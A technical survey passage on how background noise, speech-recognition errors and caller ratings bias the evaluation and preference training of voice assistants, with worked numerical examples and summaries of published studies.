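If nobody recorded the probabilities or the noise, the developer has to estimate the probabilities from the log. The assistant confirmed half of all logged calls, and dividing by 0.5 gives the misleading 72.5% again. A common check is whether the weights of the confirmed calls add up to the total number of calls, but this does not reveal the error because they add up to 2,000 with either the right or the wrong probabilities. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that estimates for systems that recommend products or media can also be severely biased without existing diagnostics revealing it.

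### A chatbot that learned from users' scores

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams. People chatted with it through Amazon's Echo speaker and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Twenty-two response models proposed replies, and a policy chose one.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the user's final score from 23 features, such as the length of the reply and whether the user's last remark suggested confusion. The features did not include the recogniser's confidence, so the model could have learned to give a low reward to types of reply that were common in badly recognised conversations. The paper doesn't test whether this happened. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with real scores, which the researchers attribute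 to limited data and to the many influences on a user's score, including recognition errors.

The researchers' evidence on recognition errors is weaker than they imply. They report a rank correlation of 0.05 to 0.09 between the recogniser's confidence and users' scores, and conclude that recognition plays an important role in satisfaction. They later call this correlation negative, which is probably a slip, since it makes more sense for users to give higher scores when the recogniser is more confident. Whatever its sign, a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. However, confidence is an imperfect measure of errors, and the researchers also read the logs. Most conversations contained several recognition errors, and users were clearly frustrated in those with a great many.

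Serban and colleagues thought that recognition errors probably affected some of their policies more than others, and planned to compare the policies again in typed conversations. Typing would remove the recognition errors, but also much of the reason to confirm. In the example above, confirming is worth 5 points in quiet calls and 20 in noisy ones, so a typed test would probably give a result closer to 5.

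### Recognition and satisfaction in older systems

Studies of earlier telephone systems found a much stronger link between recognition and satisfaction. Many used *PARADISE*, a method that Walker, Litman and colleagues published in 1997. It uses regression to find how much task success and drawbacks such as extra turns each help predict users' satisfaction. The resulting formula can then score new conversations without asking the users.

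The paper illustrates the method with invented data on two train-timetable agents, only one of which explicitly confirmed what it had heard. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances, the turns spent correcting misunderstandings, a weight of −0.78. The confirming agent had higher average task success, 0.83 against 0.66 on a scale corrected for chance. But it also had 27 repair utterances per conversation against about 10, so its overall score was lower, at −0.44 against 0.44.

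Using this formula as a reward would discourage confirmation. If mishearings caused both the repairs and the low ratings, some of the −0.78 would be due to the mishearings. The invented data can only illustrate this risk. In the real study of timetable agents that inspired the example, the confirming agent needed fewer repairs.

Recognition accuracy became part of the formula when researchers applied the method to real calls. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues analysed 36 calls by 12 people. Recognition had a weight of 0.63 and the number of user turns had a weight of −0.32, and together they explained 42% of the variation in satisfaction. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan also found that recognition was the strongest predictor, using 80 calls to TOOT, a train-timetable service.

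*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) reports experiments from about a decade earlier that used a weighted formula as the reward for training an email assistant. In 219 calls, recognition had twice the weight of task completion, 0.54 against 0.27. The share of turns in which the assistant said it hadn't understood had a positive weight, 0.15. The recognition score already counted these turns, so the positive weight may only offset part of that score, rather than show that asking people to repeat themselves helps when recognition is equally good.

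Recent studies also report correlations that developers could misread. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), which covers about 5,000 rated conversations, ratings were slightly lower when the greeting or the search for a task took more turns (correlations of −0.16 and −0.08). The researchers suggest that the extra turns may reflect early difficulties or frustration, but a developer might conclude that the assistant should ask fewer questions at those stages. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78, across 776 conversations, between users' ratings of how effectively a voice assistant did the task and their overall satisfaction. The same person gave both ratings, so a general good or bad impression could have influenced both.

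### Adjusting for noise

If the log records the noise level, a developer can compare the actions separately in quiet and noisy calls and then average the results. In the example, this gives the correct 82.5% for confirming and 70% for acting at once.

Adjusting for noise is very sensitive to errors in measuring it. Suppose the old assistant reacted to the real noise, but the log contains only a noise label that is sometimes wrong, regardless of the assistant's action or the call's outcome.

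| Calls with the wrong noise label | Confirming, after adjustment | Acting at once, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| 10% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| 20% | 74.2% | 83.3% |

When one label in ten is wrong, acting at once already looks better than confirming. The assistant confirmed most noisy calls, so most of the noisy calls mislabelled "quiet" are confirmed ones, and they lower the success rate for confirming in the "quiet" group.

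Recogniser confidence can substitute for a noise label, but it can be inaccurate. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reports that one common confidence score was off by 1.75 percentage points on average but by 20.04 in its worst range. Another method cut the average error to 0.43 points but raised the worst error to 21.22. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence also varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. A developer who changes recognisers therefore can't assume that a score of 0.8 still means the same thing.

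The adjustment can still work when the score is poorly calibrated. If the old assistant used only the logged score and chance to decide whether to ask, calls with the same score are comparable even when the score is a bad estimate of accuracy. The adjustment depends on whether the log contains everything that influenced the decision, so a perfectly calibrated score from a different recogniser might be less useful than the poor score the assistant used.

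A strict rule also makes it hard to compare asking for a repeat with carrying on. The Alexa Prize chatbot asked users to repeat themselves whenever speech recognition confidence fell below a threshold, and otherwise ignored the score. At any given score, it therefore either always asked or never did. At best, a developer could compare turns just below the threshold with turns just above it, which would reveal little about very noisy calls.

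A developer can also adjust for too much, because recognition accuracy over a whole call depends partly on the assistant's behaviour. When Walker, Hindle and colleagues randomly assigned people to two versions of the email assistant, recognition scored 0.90 in the version that asked narrow questions and 0.72 in the one that let users speak freely. In TOOT, recognition scored 88% in the version that asked narrow questions and confirmed the answers, compared with 58% in a freer version that didn't confirm. Comparing only calls with equally good recognition would remove the benefit of making callers easier to understand. The adjustment should use noise or confidence measured before the decision.

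A log with no usable measure may still narrow the possible answers. In the example, 725 of the 1,000 confirmed calls succeeded, and nobody knows how the other 1,000 would have gone with confirmation. The success rate is therefore between 36% and 86% for always confirming, and between 43% and 93% for always acting at once. These ranges overlap too much to show which action is better. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* derives narrower worst-case bounds when the hidden factor influences only one decision, but the developer has to justify that assumption with information from outside the log.

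### Randomising some questions

If the assistant decides at random whether to confirm, noise can't influence the choice. In the example, about 200 calls with each action would give the difference in success rates a standard error of about four points, small enough to detect a real benefit of 12.5 points.

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments from about a decade earlier with NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. During training, when the system obtained an activity, place or time, it chose at random whether to confirm it. The researchers recorded each choice along with the recogniser's confidence (low, medium or high). Callers had set tasks, so software could check whether the final database search was correct. After 311 calls, the system had learned to confirm mainly when confidence was low.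 In tests of the learned system, new callers completed 64% of tasks, up from 52% during training, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Random choices also let the researchers estimate how other policies would have done, by finding training calls in which every choice happened to match a given policy. However, only 5 to 15 calls matched each policy they compared. Of the 12 calls that matched the learned policy, 10 (83%) had succeeded, well above the 64% it achieved with new callers. Part of that gap may be because the researchers had chosen the policy for its good results in the same training data.

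Serban and colleagues randomly assigned users to policies and ran the policies at the same time. This mattered because the mix of users changed from week to week. One policy averaged 3.15, 2.92 and 3.06 in three successive tests. In an estimate from old conversations, a policy trained on logged scores beat one trained in simulation by 2.45 to 2.08, but in the first live test the simulation-trained policy won by 3.15 to 2.86. The two did not differ significantly in later tests. The researchers had warned that the estimate was biased for technical reasons, so confounding by noise may not have caused the error.

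Random assignment can still fail if some outcomes are missing. Serban and colleagues left out conversations that users didn't rate. If people on noisy lines hang up without rating when the assistant asks questions, the rated calls in each group are no longer comparable.

Randomising the whole call also reveals less about the effect of a single question. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of assigning someone to a conversational policy from the effect of one message, and argues that each needs its own assumptions. By the third turn, the assistant's next question depends on what has already gone wrong. In TOOT, for example, some users could switch the system to narrower questions or more confirmation during the call, and one did so after it had misunderstood two requests. Calls with a switch may therefore have been difficult from the start. The random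 comparison was between people who could switch, who completed 80% of tasks, and people who couldn't, who completed 55%. To measure the effect of a particular question, the assistant should choose at random whether to ask it at the moment when it could.

The experiment also has to let clarifying questions prevent mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) randomly assigned people to an assistant that asked clarifying questions or to one that didn't. In both groups, each person received one correct response and two with a planted mistake. This design can isolate how people react to being asked, but it can't measure how often a question prevents a mistake.

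Some callers in a randomised trial will get the worse action. In the noisy calls above, every 100 skipped confirmations would cause about 20 extra failures. A company could randomise only for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as looking up an order, but the results might not apply to cancellations.

### Repeating the same noise

Another solution is a simulator that can play the same recording several times and have the assistant confirm in some attempts and act at once in others. The caller's words and the background noise up to the decision are then identical, so they can't explain a difference in success. A developer using GRPO would still have to avoid the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation.

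The attempts don't stay identical, because the caller has to answer a confirmation question and noise during that answer affects whether the question helps. A simulator that adds noise only to the first request would make confirming look more useful than it is. Real callers may also speak louder or move somewhere quieter once they realise the assistant is mishearing them.

Giving people the same task doesn't make their calls comparable. All 20 TOOT users had the same four tasks, but their voices differed, and they called from their own office telephones on different lines. In their tests with added noise, Bogavelli and colleagues repeated the same scenarios, but they compared whole systems instead of comparing asking with not asking.

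### Callers whom the recogniser often mishears

If a company drops confirmation because of the misleading totals, the success rate falls by 5 points for quiet callers and 20 points for noisy callers. When an accent causes the difficulty, the same people bear the larger loss on every call. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) found a gap of 21.3 percentage points in word error rate across seven accents, using an older recogniser. The τ-Voice accent tests also showed that the gap depends on the system.

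Adjusting for confidence may not protect these callers. Suppose the recogniser gives order numbers a confidence score of 0.9. Numbers with this score are wrong 4% of the time for 90% of callers, but 20% of the time for the rest, who have a less familiar accent. The average error rate is 5.6%. In the invented shop, reading the number back was worthwhile only when the error rate was above about 6%, so a policy that receives only the score will learn to act at once. That is the best single rule for all callers together, but it lowers the minority's success rate by 17 points. These figures are invented, and Parekh measured errors, not confidence, but the example shows that removing confounding from the average doesn't make the policy suitable for everyone.

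Average results can hide such losses. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE could not distinguish between user groups. In NJFun, the learned policy raised completion of callers' later tasks from 46% to 69%, but completion of their first two tasks fell from 66% to 55%. The fall was not statistically significant, but a service used mostly by first-time callers would need to check it.

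Broad group labels are too crude to solve this problem. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke to Amazon's Alexa. It made no recognition errors for half of them, while error rates for the others ranged from 0.61% to 30.91%. Confirming every request from the whole group would waste the time of many people whose speech was already recognised correctly.

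Evidence from the call itself may be more useful. NJFun's policy took into account whether the system had already had trouble understanding the caller. With this input, an assistant can learn to confirm more often after a caller has corrected it, without anyone labelling the caller's accent. It would still miss the problem if the recogniser misheard a caller with high confidence and the caller had not yet had a chance to object.

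## How transcription errors reverse preference labels

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so one mistranscribed word can reverse it. Suppose a caller says "cancel order fifteen" and the transcript reads "cancel order fifty." A grader who sees only the transcript has to choose between "Cancelling order fifty" and "Did you say fifteen?" The grader will probably choose the cancellation, because the question seems unnecessary. Someone who had heard the caller would choose the question.

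### A misheard request, a garbled reply and a lost complaint

In this example, the recogniser mistranscribed the caller's request. The grader made a sensible choice based on the transcript, so a more careful grader with the same transcript would not help.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence that language models used as graders tend to favour the cancellation. It compares human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 telecom and retail conversations. In one set of telecom calls, the human score for reaching the caller's goal after a recognition error averaged 0.055, while GPT-4.1's averaged about 0.32. The human annotator counted 36% of the agent's confirmations as necessary, and GPT-4.1 only about 17%. A grader that is lenient about unrepaired errors and strict about questions would favour "Cancelling order fifty".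 In the matching retail calls, GPT-4.1 was again more lenient about recovery but counted more confirmations as necessary than the annotator did. Recovery was also hard for people to judge, and three annotators gave it average scores of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26 in another set of retail calls. All these scores are for whole conversations, so they apply to choices between two replies only by analogy.

Errors can also come from transcribing the assistant's reply, which is necessary when the assistant speaks and the grader reads. Suppose a speech-to-speech model hears "fifteen" correctly and says "I've cancelled order fifteen", but the grader's recogniser writes "fifty". The grader then rejects a correct reply. This label is wrong if people would have understood the reply, though the rejection is sometimes fair because the caller may have misheard the same unclear word.

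Finally, the recogniser can mishear the caller's reaction. Suppose the assistant says "I've cancelled order fifty" and the caller replies "No, fifteen". If the recogniser writes "Now, fifty", the complaint disappears from the transcript and the grader has no reason to mark the cancellation as the worse response. This error is likely to accompany the first, since the recogniser has already misheard "fifteen" from the same caller on the same line.

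The harm depends on which kind of model is being trained. In a cascade, a label that favours "Cancelling order fifty" teaches the language model to act on transcripts without checking them. The same label teaches a speech-to-speech model to cancel order fifty when the user says "fifteen". If the model recognised the number correctly before training, the label makes it worse at something it could already do.

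### How flips change what a model learns

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For responses A and B to the same conversation x,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The margin is the difference between the scores. A margin of 0 means an even split, and 2.20 means 90% of labels favour A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

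Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It starts from a frozen copy of the original model, π_ref, and adjusts the policy π to minimise

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))])

The expression inside σ is the margin. The loss falls when the policy makes the chosen response more likely than the original model did, or the rejected one less likely. The number β controls how far the policy moves from the original model for a given margin.

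Let p be the probability that people who heard the caller would prefer the better response, and suppose that errors flip a share f of the labels at random. Then

recorded preference = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

If users prefer the better response with probability p = 0.9 and transcription errors reverse labels with probability f = 0.2, the recorded preference is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the margin in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.05. As long as f is below one half, most labels still favour the better response, much as random errors in success-or-failure rewards do not change the ranking of actions.

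The effect of this weakening depends on β. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of the better one are e^(margin/β). With β = 1, the flips reduce those odds from 9:1 to about 2.8:1. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 35,000:1 even with the flips. Training would normally stop well before that, but a small β makes a weak preference nearly as decisive as a strong one, even when the flips have reversed it.

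Flips caused by mishearing are unlikely to be spread evenly across calls. Suppose the recogniser gets the order number wrong in 20% of calls, and labels flip in 80% of those calls and 5% of the others. The average flip rate across all calls is then 20%.

| | Share of pairs | Flip rate | Labels favouring the better response | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number recognised correctly | 80% | 5% | 86% | 1.82 |
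| Number misheard | 20% | 80% | 26% | −1.05 |
| All pairs together | 100% | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |

The bottom row is the same as with random flips, but the preference is reversed in the calls with a misheard number. A model can learn this reversal if its input lets it tell those calls from the others. A speech-to-speech model could use the sound of the number or the noise on the line. A cascade's language model has less information for telling the calls apart, though it might learn the reversal for a kind of request that the recogniser often gets wrong.

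Developers usually check a reward model by setting some labelled pairs aside and counting how often the model agrees with the labels. In this example, a model that had learned the reversal would agree with 83.6% of the labels, while one that always preferred the better response would agree with only 74%. A developer who relied on this check would therefore choose the reversed model.

### Correct labels can also discourage questions

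Suppose somebody listens to every call in the invented shop and correctly labels which reply is better, acting at once or reading the order number back. In 80 of every 100 calls the transcript is right, and the listener prefers acting at once because it saves a turn. In the other 20 the transcript is wrong, and the listener prefers the read-back.

A policy that receives only the transcript can't distinguish these calls, so it learns that acting at once is the better reply 80% of the time, a margin of 1.39. But reading back is the better policy overall, because it loses only 0.05 in each of the 80 calls and gains an average of 0.80 in each of the other 20. The labels don't reflect this because they record only which reply is better, not by how much.

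A developer could therefore weight each pair by the size of the difference, or labellers could compare the replies' policy scores, which account for the risk of mishearing. The problem is smaller for a speech-to-speech model because the audio may show which calls need a clarifying question. This is derived from the shop's invented figures, not from an experiment.

### How published projects make their labels

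*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) trained a model that continues recorded speech without using text. The model produced five continuations of each recording, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed them, and a language model scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. In the first round, continuations that scored 3 or more could become the chosen response and those that scored 1 the rejected one. A separate filter rejected repetitive speech. The recordings were audiobooks, so there were no callers to mishear, but Whisper could still mistranscribe a garbled continuation, which could lead to a wrong label.

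The researchers' one direct precaution against recognition errors was to end each opening passage between two words, because half a word could have caused errors in the transcript of what followed. The model might also have learned to exploit the recogniser and the grader by producing noisy speech that scored well, so they ran an automatic test of audio quality. Quality stayed about level in the smaller model and rose in the larger one. That test would not catch a clearly spoken "fifteen" that Whisper transcribed as "fifty".

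Listening tests provide better evidence about the labels. People's average rating of how meaningful the continuations were rose from 3.48 to 3.73 out of 5 after training. The labels must therefore have been useful overall, though an average can't rule out reversals on names or numbers. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by its agreement with held-out labels, the same check that favoured the reversed model in the example above.

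Grading the text from which a spoken reply is generated avoids errors in transcribing that reply. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a model that transcribes the other speaker, writes a text reply, and then speaks it. Their grader scored the text reply, so errors in transcribing the spoken version couldn't affect the label. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for spoken Chinese, also scores text and audio output separately to limit the effect of transcription errors. Neither design corrects errors in transcribing the other speaker's request. If the grader reads the model's own transcript of that request, it will approve a reply that answers the mistranscribed version well.

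Arora and colleagues also made 61,000 pairs labelled by recognition errors. Both responses in a pair had the same text. The chosen recording was the one that a recogniser transcribed with the fewest errors, and the rejected recording had a word error rate at least five percentage points higher. Training on these pairs alone cut the model's word error rate from 6.1% to 3.3%. But the rule gives every word the same weight. In a 25-word reply, saying "fifteen" so unclearly that the recogniser writes "fifty" adds only four points, which is too few to create a pair if the other recording is transcribed perfectly.

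Live conversations raise all three problems. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, let members of the public talk to Moshi, a speech-to-speech model. They transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio. A language model looked for problematic turns and wrote better replies, and a speech synthesiser then turned both sides back into audio. The dataset has more than 150,000 preference pairs. After training, the model's scores rose by an average of 3.1% on three question-answering tests and 6.9% on two safety tests.

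Resynthesizing the audio can make a preference label that was wrong for the real conversation correct for the training data. Suppose Moshi correctly answers a question about order fifteen, but the transcript of the question says "fifty". The grader marks the reply as a mistake and writes one about order fifty. The synthetic caller also says "fifty", so the new reply fits the training audio. However, that audio lacks the real caller's voice and the line noise, so the model isn't trained on the speech that caused the error. If the transcript omits a complaint, the error is harder to repair, because the grader may never notice the problematic turn and so may never create a preference pair. Nobody can check later, because the original audio has been discarded. These consequences are inferred from the design, not measured.

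Some newer projects give the grader audio of the speech. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) made preference pairs to train DPO models, which they compared with their own method. A model produced eight spoken answers to each prompt, and a grader given audio of the question and answers scored each answer for content and for sound. The best and worst answers became a pair if their combined scores differed by at least 0.5.

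Preference training can also fail for reasons other than wrong labels. In their experiments, one model's average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 55.0 to 35.1 when DPO adjusted both the text and the speech it produced, but only to 54.4 when DPO adjusted the text alone. The researchers attribute the larger drop to spreading one preference over a long sequence of speech units, most of which had little to do with it.

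In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled preference pairs by how they built them, rather than asking a grader which response was better. In most pairs, the chosen version was a recording of real people and the rejected one was synthetic speech with the same words. In the rest, both were synthetic, and the chosen one had a more conversational style. A recognition error can't flip these labels, because they were set before anything was transcribed. The team's reward model, trained on the audio with the Bradley–Terry loss, ranked 96.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for a system that relied partly on Whisper transcripts.

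Most of that gap doesn't measure how well either system understood a request. When two recordings contain the same words, an accurate transcript can't show which one is real. The labels were also imperfect for reasons unrelated to mishearing. On 20 random pairs, people agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time, with a standard error of 9.5 points.

Lin, Arora, Chen and their colleagues do not report how often recognition errors flipped labels, so the 20% and 80% flip rates above are invented.

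### Filters and corrected losses

Discarding pairs with similar scores is a common precaution, but the filter in *WavAlign* removes only ties if the grader gives whole numbers from 1 to 5. The combined score is the average of the content and sound scores, so unequal combined scores differ by at least 0.5. In tests of five graders, automatic content scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.55 to 1.06 points, depending on the grader. Part of this difference came from graders that were consistently too harsh, which would not affect a comparison between two answers.

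A stricter filter may not help with a misheard entity, because such an error can produce a large gap between scores. After reading "cancel order fifty", a grader might give "Cancelling order fifty" a 5 and "Did you say fifteen?" a 2. At the flip rates in the table, 1,000 pairs would include 160 flipped labels among the 200 pairs with a misheard number and 40 among the other 800. Suppose the filter removes those 40 and 360 correctly labeled pairs with close scores, but keeps every pair with a misheard number. The share of flipped labels then rises from 20% to 27%.

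A corrected loss allows for flips instead of trying to remove them. Let d be the margin in favour of the recorded choice and L(d) = −log σ(d) the ordinary loss. If a share f of labels is flipped at random, the developer can use

corrected loss = [(1 − f)L(d) − f × L(−d)] / (1 − 2f)

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, the correction turns a recorded preference of 74% into (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90% and restores the margin of 2.20. Like the backward correction for rewards, it gets noisier as errors increase, and it fails completely when half the labels are flipped.

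If the flips are concentrated in misheard calls, correcting for the average flip rate does harm. In the table, 26% of labels favour the better response when the recogniser misheard the number. The correction changes this to (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 10%, so the margin goes from −1.05 to −2.20 and the reversed preference becomes about twice as strong. For the other calls, the formula gives 110%, which is impossible, and training would push the margin up without limit.

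Using a separate flip rate for each group gives the correct 90% for both. But the developer must then know which calls contain a misheard number, and could instead correct those transcripts and ask for new labels. Separate rates are more useful for groups that the developer can identify without listening to every call, such as order numbers on mobile lines. The developer could estimate the rates from a sample of each group's audio.

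### More transcripts, or the audio itself

A grader could also receive several possible transcripts of each request. Suppose the user said "fifteen", but the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of 0.6 and "fifteen" 0.4. If the grader would favour cancelling order fifty with probability 0.9 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second, the combined preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. Training on that figure instead of a yes-or-no label gives a margin of 0.32 in favour of the cancellation, compared with 2.20 if the grader reads only "fifty". The label still favours the wrong action, but it does much less damage.

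Disagreement between two recognisers is more useful for choosing which recordings a person should listen to than for choosing which pairs to discard. The invented shop's two recognisers make independent errors and never the same one. They agree in 64% of calls, and in all of these the transcript is correct. Discarding the other calls removes every reversed label, but it also removes every call in which the question was the better reply, so a cascade trained on the rest would learn never to ask. Listening only to the recordings on which recognisers disagree still misses any mistake that both make.

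A grader that receives the request as audio can correct the label directly if it interprets speech more accurately than the recogniser. The evidence on whether current models do so is mixed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that language models' grades matched human grades more closely when the models graded transcripts annotated with tone and background sound than when they graded the raw audio. The advantage was greatest for non-verbal cues. Scoring responses against written criteria also matched human judgments better than choosing between two responses did, which suggests that developers should score each reply separately and then derive the preference from the scores.

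The grader tests by Chen and colleagues show a similar weakness in judging sound. When five models ranked several spoken answers to the same prompt, their rank correlations with human scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 for content and from 0.09 to 0.51 for sound quality. However, the people scoring content read transcripts of the answers. If a transcript was wrong and a model interpreted the audio correctly, the comparison would count against the model. These tests therefore can't show how much access to the audio helps when a recogniser makes an error.

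*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests models as graders of unsafe spoken conversations, found that audio matters most where transcripts are least faithful. The effect of a poor transcript also depended on the grader. The same change of transcript made one model a worse grader but made another more sensitive to unsafe content when it also had the audio. Developers should therefore test the recogniser and grader together rather than choose a recogniser by word error rate alone.

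Noise in a recording can affect a grader that listens to the audio. Lu and colleagues warn that a reward model may give cleaner recordings higher scores even when the conversation is worse, and they added a term to the loss that keeps scores close to zero. Comparing two replies to the same recording reduces this problem, because the noise in the request is the same for both. The comparison doesn't help if the grader also mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" because of the noise.

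## What callers' ratings and repetitions reveal about the component at fault

Callers know what they said without reading a transcript. A rating given by key press doesn't pass through the recogniser, so a mistranscribed word can't reverse it. But a low rating doesn't identify the component that failed. A caller who asked to cancel order fifteen and lost order fifty instead presses 0 whether the recogniser transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty" or the language model cancelled the wrong order despite a correct transcript.

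Callers also know what they asked for better than they know whether the response was correct. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that someone who hears an incorrect confirmation code can't tell from context that it is wrong. Even people who know the right words don't reliably catch errors by ear. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), people heard a recogniser's text read aloud and judged whether it contained a mistake. They were right 80% of the time at normal speed and 85% when the playback slowed down at words with low confidence scores.

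### How well callers judge success

Gašić and colleagues gave each caller a task, so they could check the callers' ratings. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. The researchers separately checked whether the assistant had supplied everything the task required. Over 24 days, 252 people rated 2,960 calls with a policy that learned from their ratings. The researchers also collected calls with a policy that acted at random and with one trained on simulated callers.

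| Policy | Calls | Rated a success | Task fully completed | Completed tasks rated a success | Incomplete tasks rated a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained in simulation | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

The ratings became less informative as the assistant improved. In the earlier notation for noisy rewards, e0 (the chance of recording a failure as a success) rises from 0.26 for the random policy to 0.68 for the simulation-trained one, while e1 falls from 0.20 to 0.06. J, which is 1 − e0 − e1, therefore drops from 0.54 to 0.26. The researchers' explanation is that callers easily notice irrational behaviour, but find a competent assistant harder to judge and tend to call it a success.

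A J of 0.26 is below the threshold in the invented shop, where reading the order number back looked worthwhile only when J was above about 0.29, given a deduction of 0.05 for the extra turn. The Cambridge reward deducted the same proportion, one point per turn out of a possible 20. If the errors were the same for both actions, ratings as unreliable as those in the bottom row would make a useful read-back look not worth the extra turn.

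Some of these disagreements were not really mistakes by the callers, because the completion check is strict and counts a failure when the caller forgets to ask for the postcode. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, add that paid callers worry that a low rating will affect their pay. Many real customers won't stay on the line to give a rating, and some who do are too polite to give a bad one.

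Gašić and colleagues also tested how much the wrong ratings mattered. In simulation, they trained one policy with errors in up to half of its inputs and another with 30% of its rewards wrong. The reward errors harmed performance much more, which fits the earlier distinction between noise in what the assistant hears and noise in its score. They then trained one policy on 1,952 rated calls from the live experiment and another on only the 1,362 of those calls in which the rating agreed with the completion check. The policy trained on fewer but more accurate ratings did better with simulated callers at error rates from 0 to 50%.

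Discarding the disputed calls wastes a lot of data. Su and colleagues report that one system needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones. The method also requires the developer to know what the caller wanted. Real customers aren't assigned a task, so the developer has nothing to compare their ratings with.

### A reward model that asks when it is unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a reward model alongside the policy. After each call, the model estimated the probability that the caller would report a success. After some initial training, the system requested a rating only if that probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used the model's prediction as the reward. The model also allowed for random errors in the ratings.

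Over three runs of 850 calls each, the model asked for a rating in 454 calls in total (18%). In the later part of training, callers rated 90.9% of its calls a success, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained on every rating as given. These ratings are again callers' opinions, so they show that people were happier with the assistant but not whether it completed more tasks.

The reward model was much worse at spotting failures than successes. Of the 2,096 calls in which it relied on its own prediction, callers considered 204 to be failures. The model identified 52% of these and rewarded the other 98 or so as successes. When it predicted a failure, it was always right. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to training data in which most calls succeeded.

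The model may also have missed failures because it never received the audio. For each turn, it received only the system's best interpretation of the caller's request, the system's beliefs, the action it took and the turn number. If the recogniser confidently turns "fifteen" into "fifty" and the assistant then cancels order fifty without trouble, those inputs look like a successful call. The model would be confident, so it wouldn't ask the caller for a rating. The researchers don't report how many of the missed failures involved mishearing, so this is an inference from the design. A developer could test it by also requesting ratings for a random sample of the calls that the model is sure about.

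In one published call, the caller's repeated request suggests a mishearing that the rating gives no sign of. The caller is looking for an expensive restaurant. The assistant offers one, and the caller asks for its address, its phone number and something that the recogniser writes as "called for any". The assistant gives the address and phone number. The caller tries again, and the recogniser's first guess is "What is the pub called for free you any?" Its fifth guess contains "post code", and the assistant reads out the postcode. The caller rated the call a success.

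### Why callers repeat themselves

People also repeat themselves when the assistant has heard them correctly. Awadallah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) found in *Characterizing and Predicting Voice Query Reformulation* that voice search users rephrase both when the system fails to recognise their words and when it recognises them but returns the wrong results.

Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) tried to distinguish the causes of reformulated requests in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*. They took 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests from the logs of a Japanese assistant. An expert developer listened to the first request in each pair and labelled what had gone wrong, if anything. The recogniser was at fault in 31.7% of pairs. In 38.7%, nothing had gone wrong, as when someone asks for today's weather and then tomorrow's. A developer who treated every similar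 follow-up request as a complaint would have punished the assistant in all of those cases.

The way people changed their requests gave some clues to the cause.

| Cause | Share of pairs | Some words replaced | Words added | Switched from voice to typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 38.7% | 58.1% | 27.1% | 1.3% |
| Recogniser | 31.7% | 74.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Language understanding | 17.3% | 41.9% | 27.9% | 1.7% |
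| Reply generation | 5.1% | 47.1% | 23.5% | 0.0% |

After a mishearing, the second request usually had different words in the same place. Some of these callers may have repeated themselves exactly, because the log contains the recognised text rather than the caller's actual words. If a caller says "fifteen" twice and the recogniser gets it right only the second time, the log shows "fifty" replaced by "fifteen". Callers who had been misunderstood rather than misheard were more likely to add words to explain what they meant.

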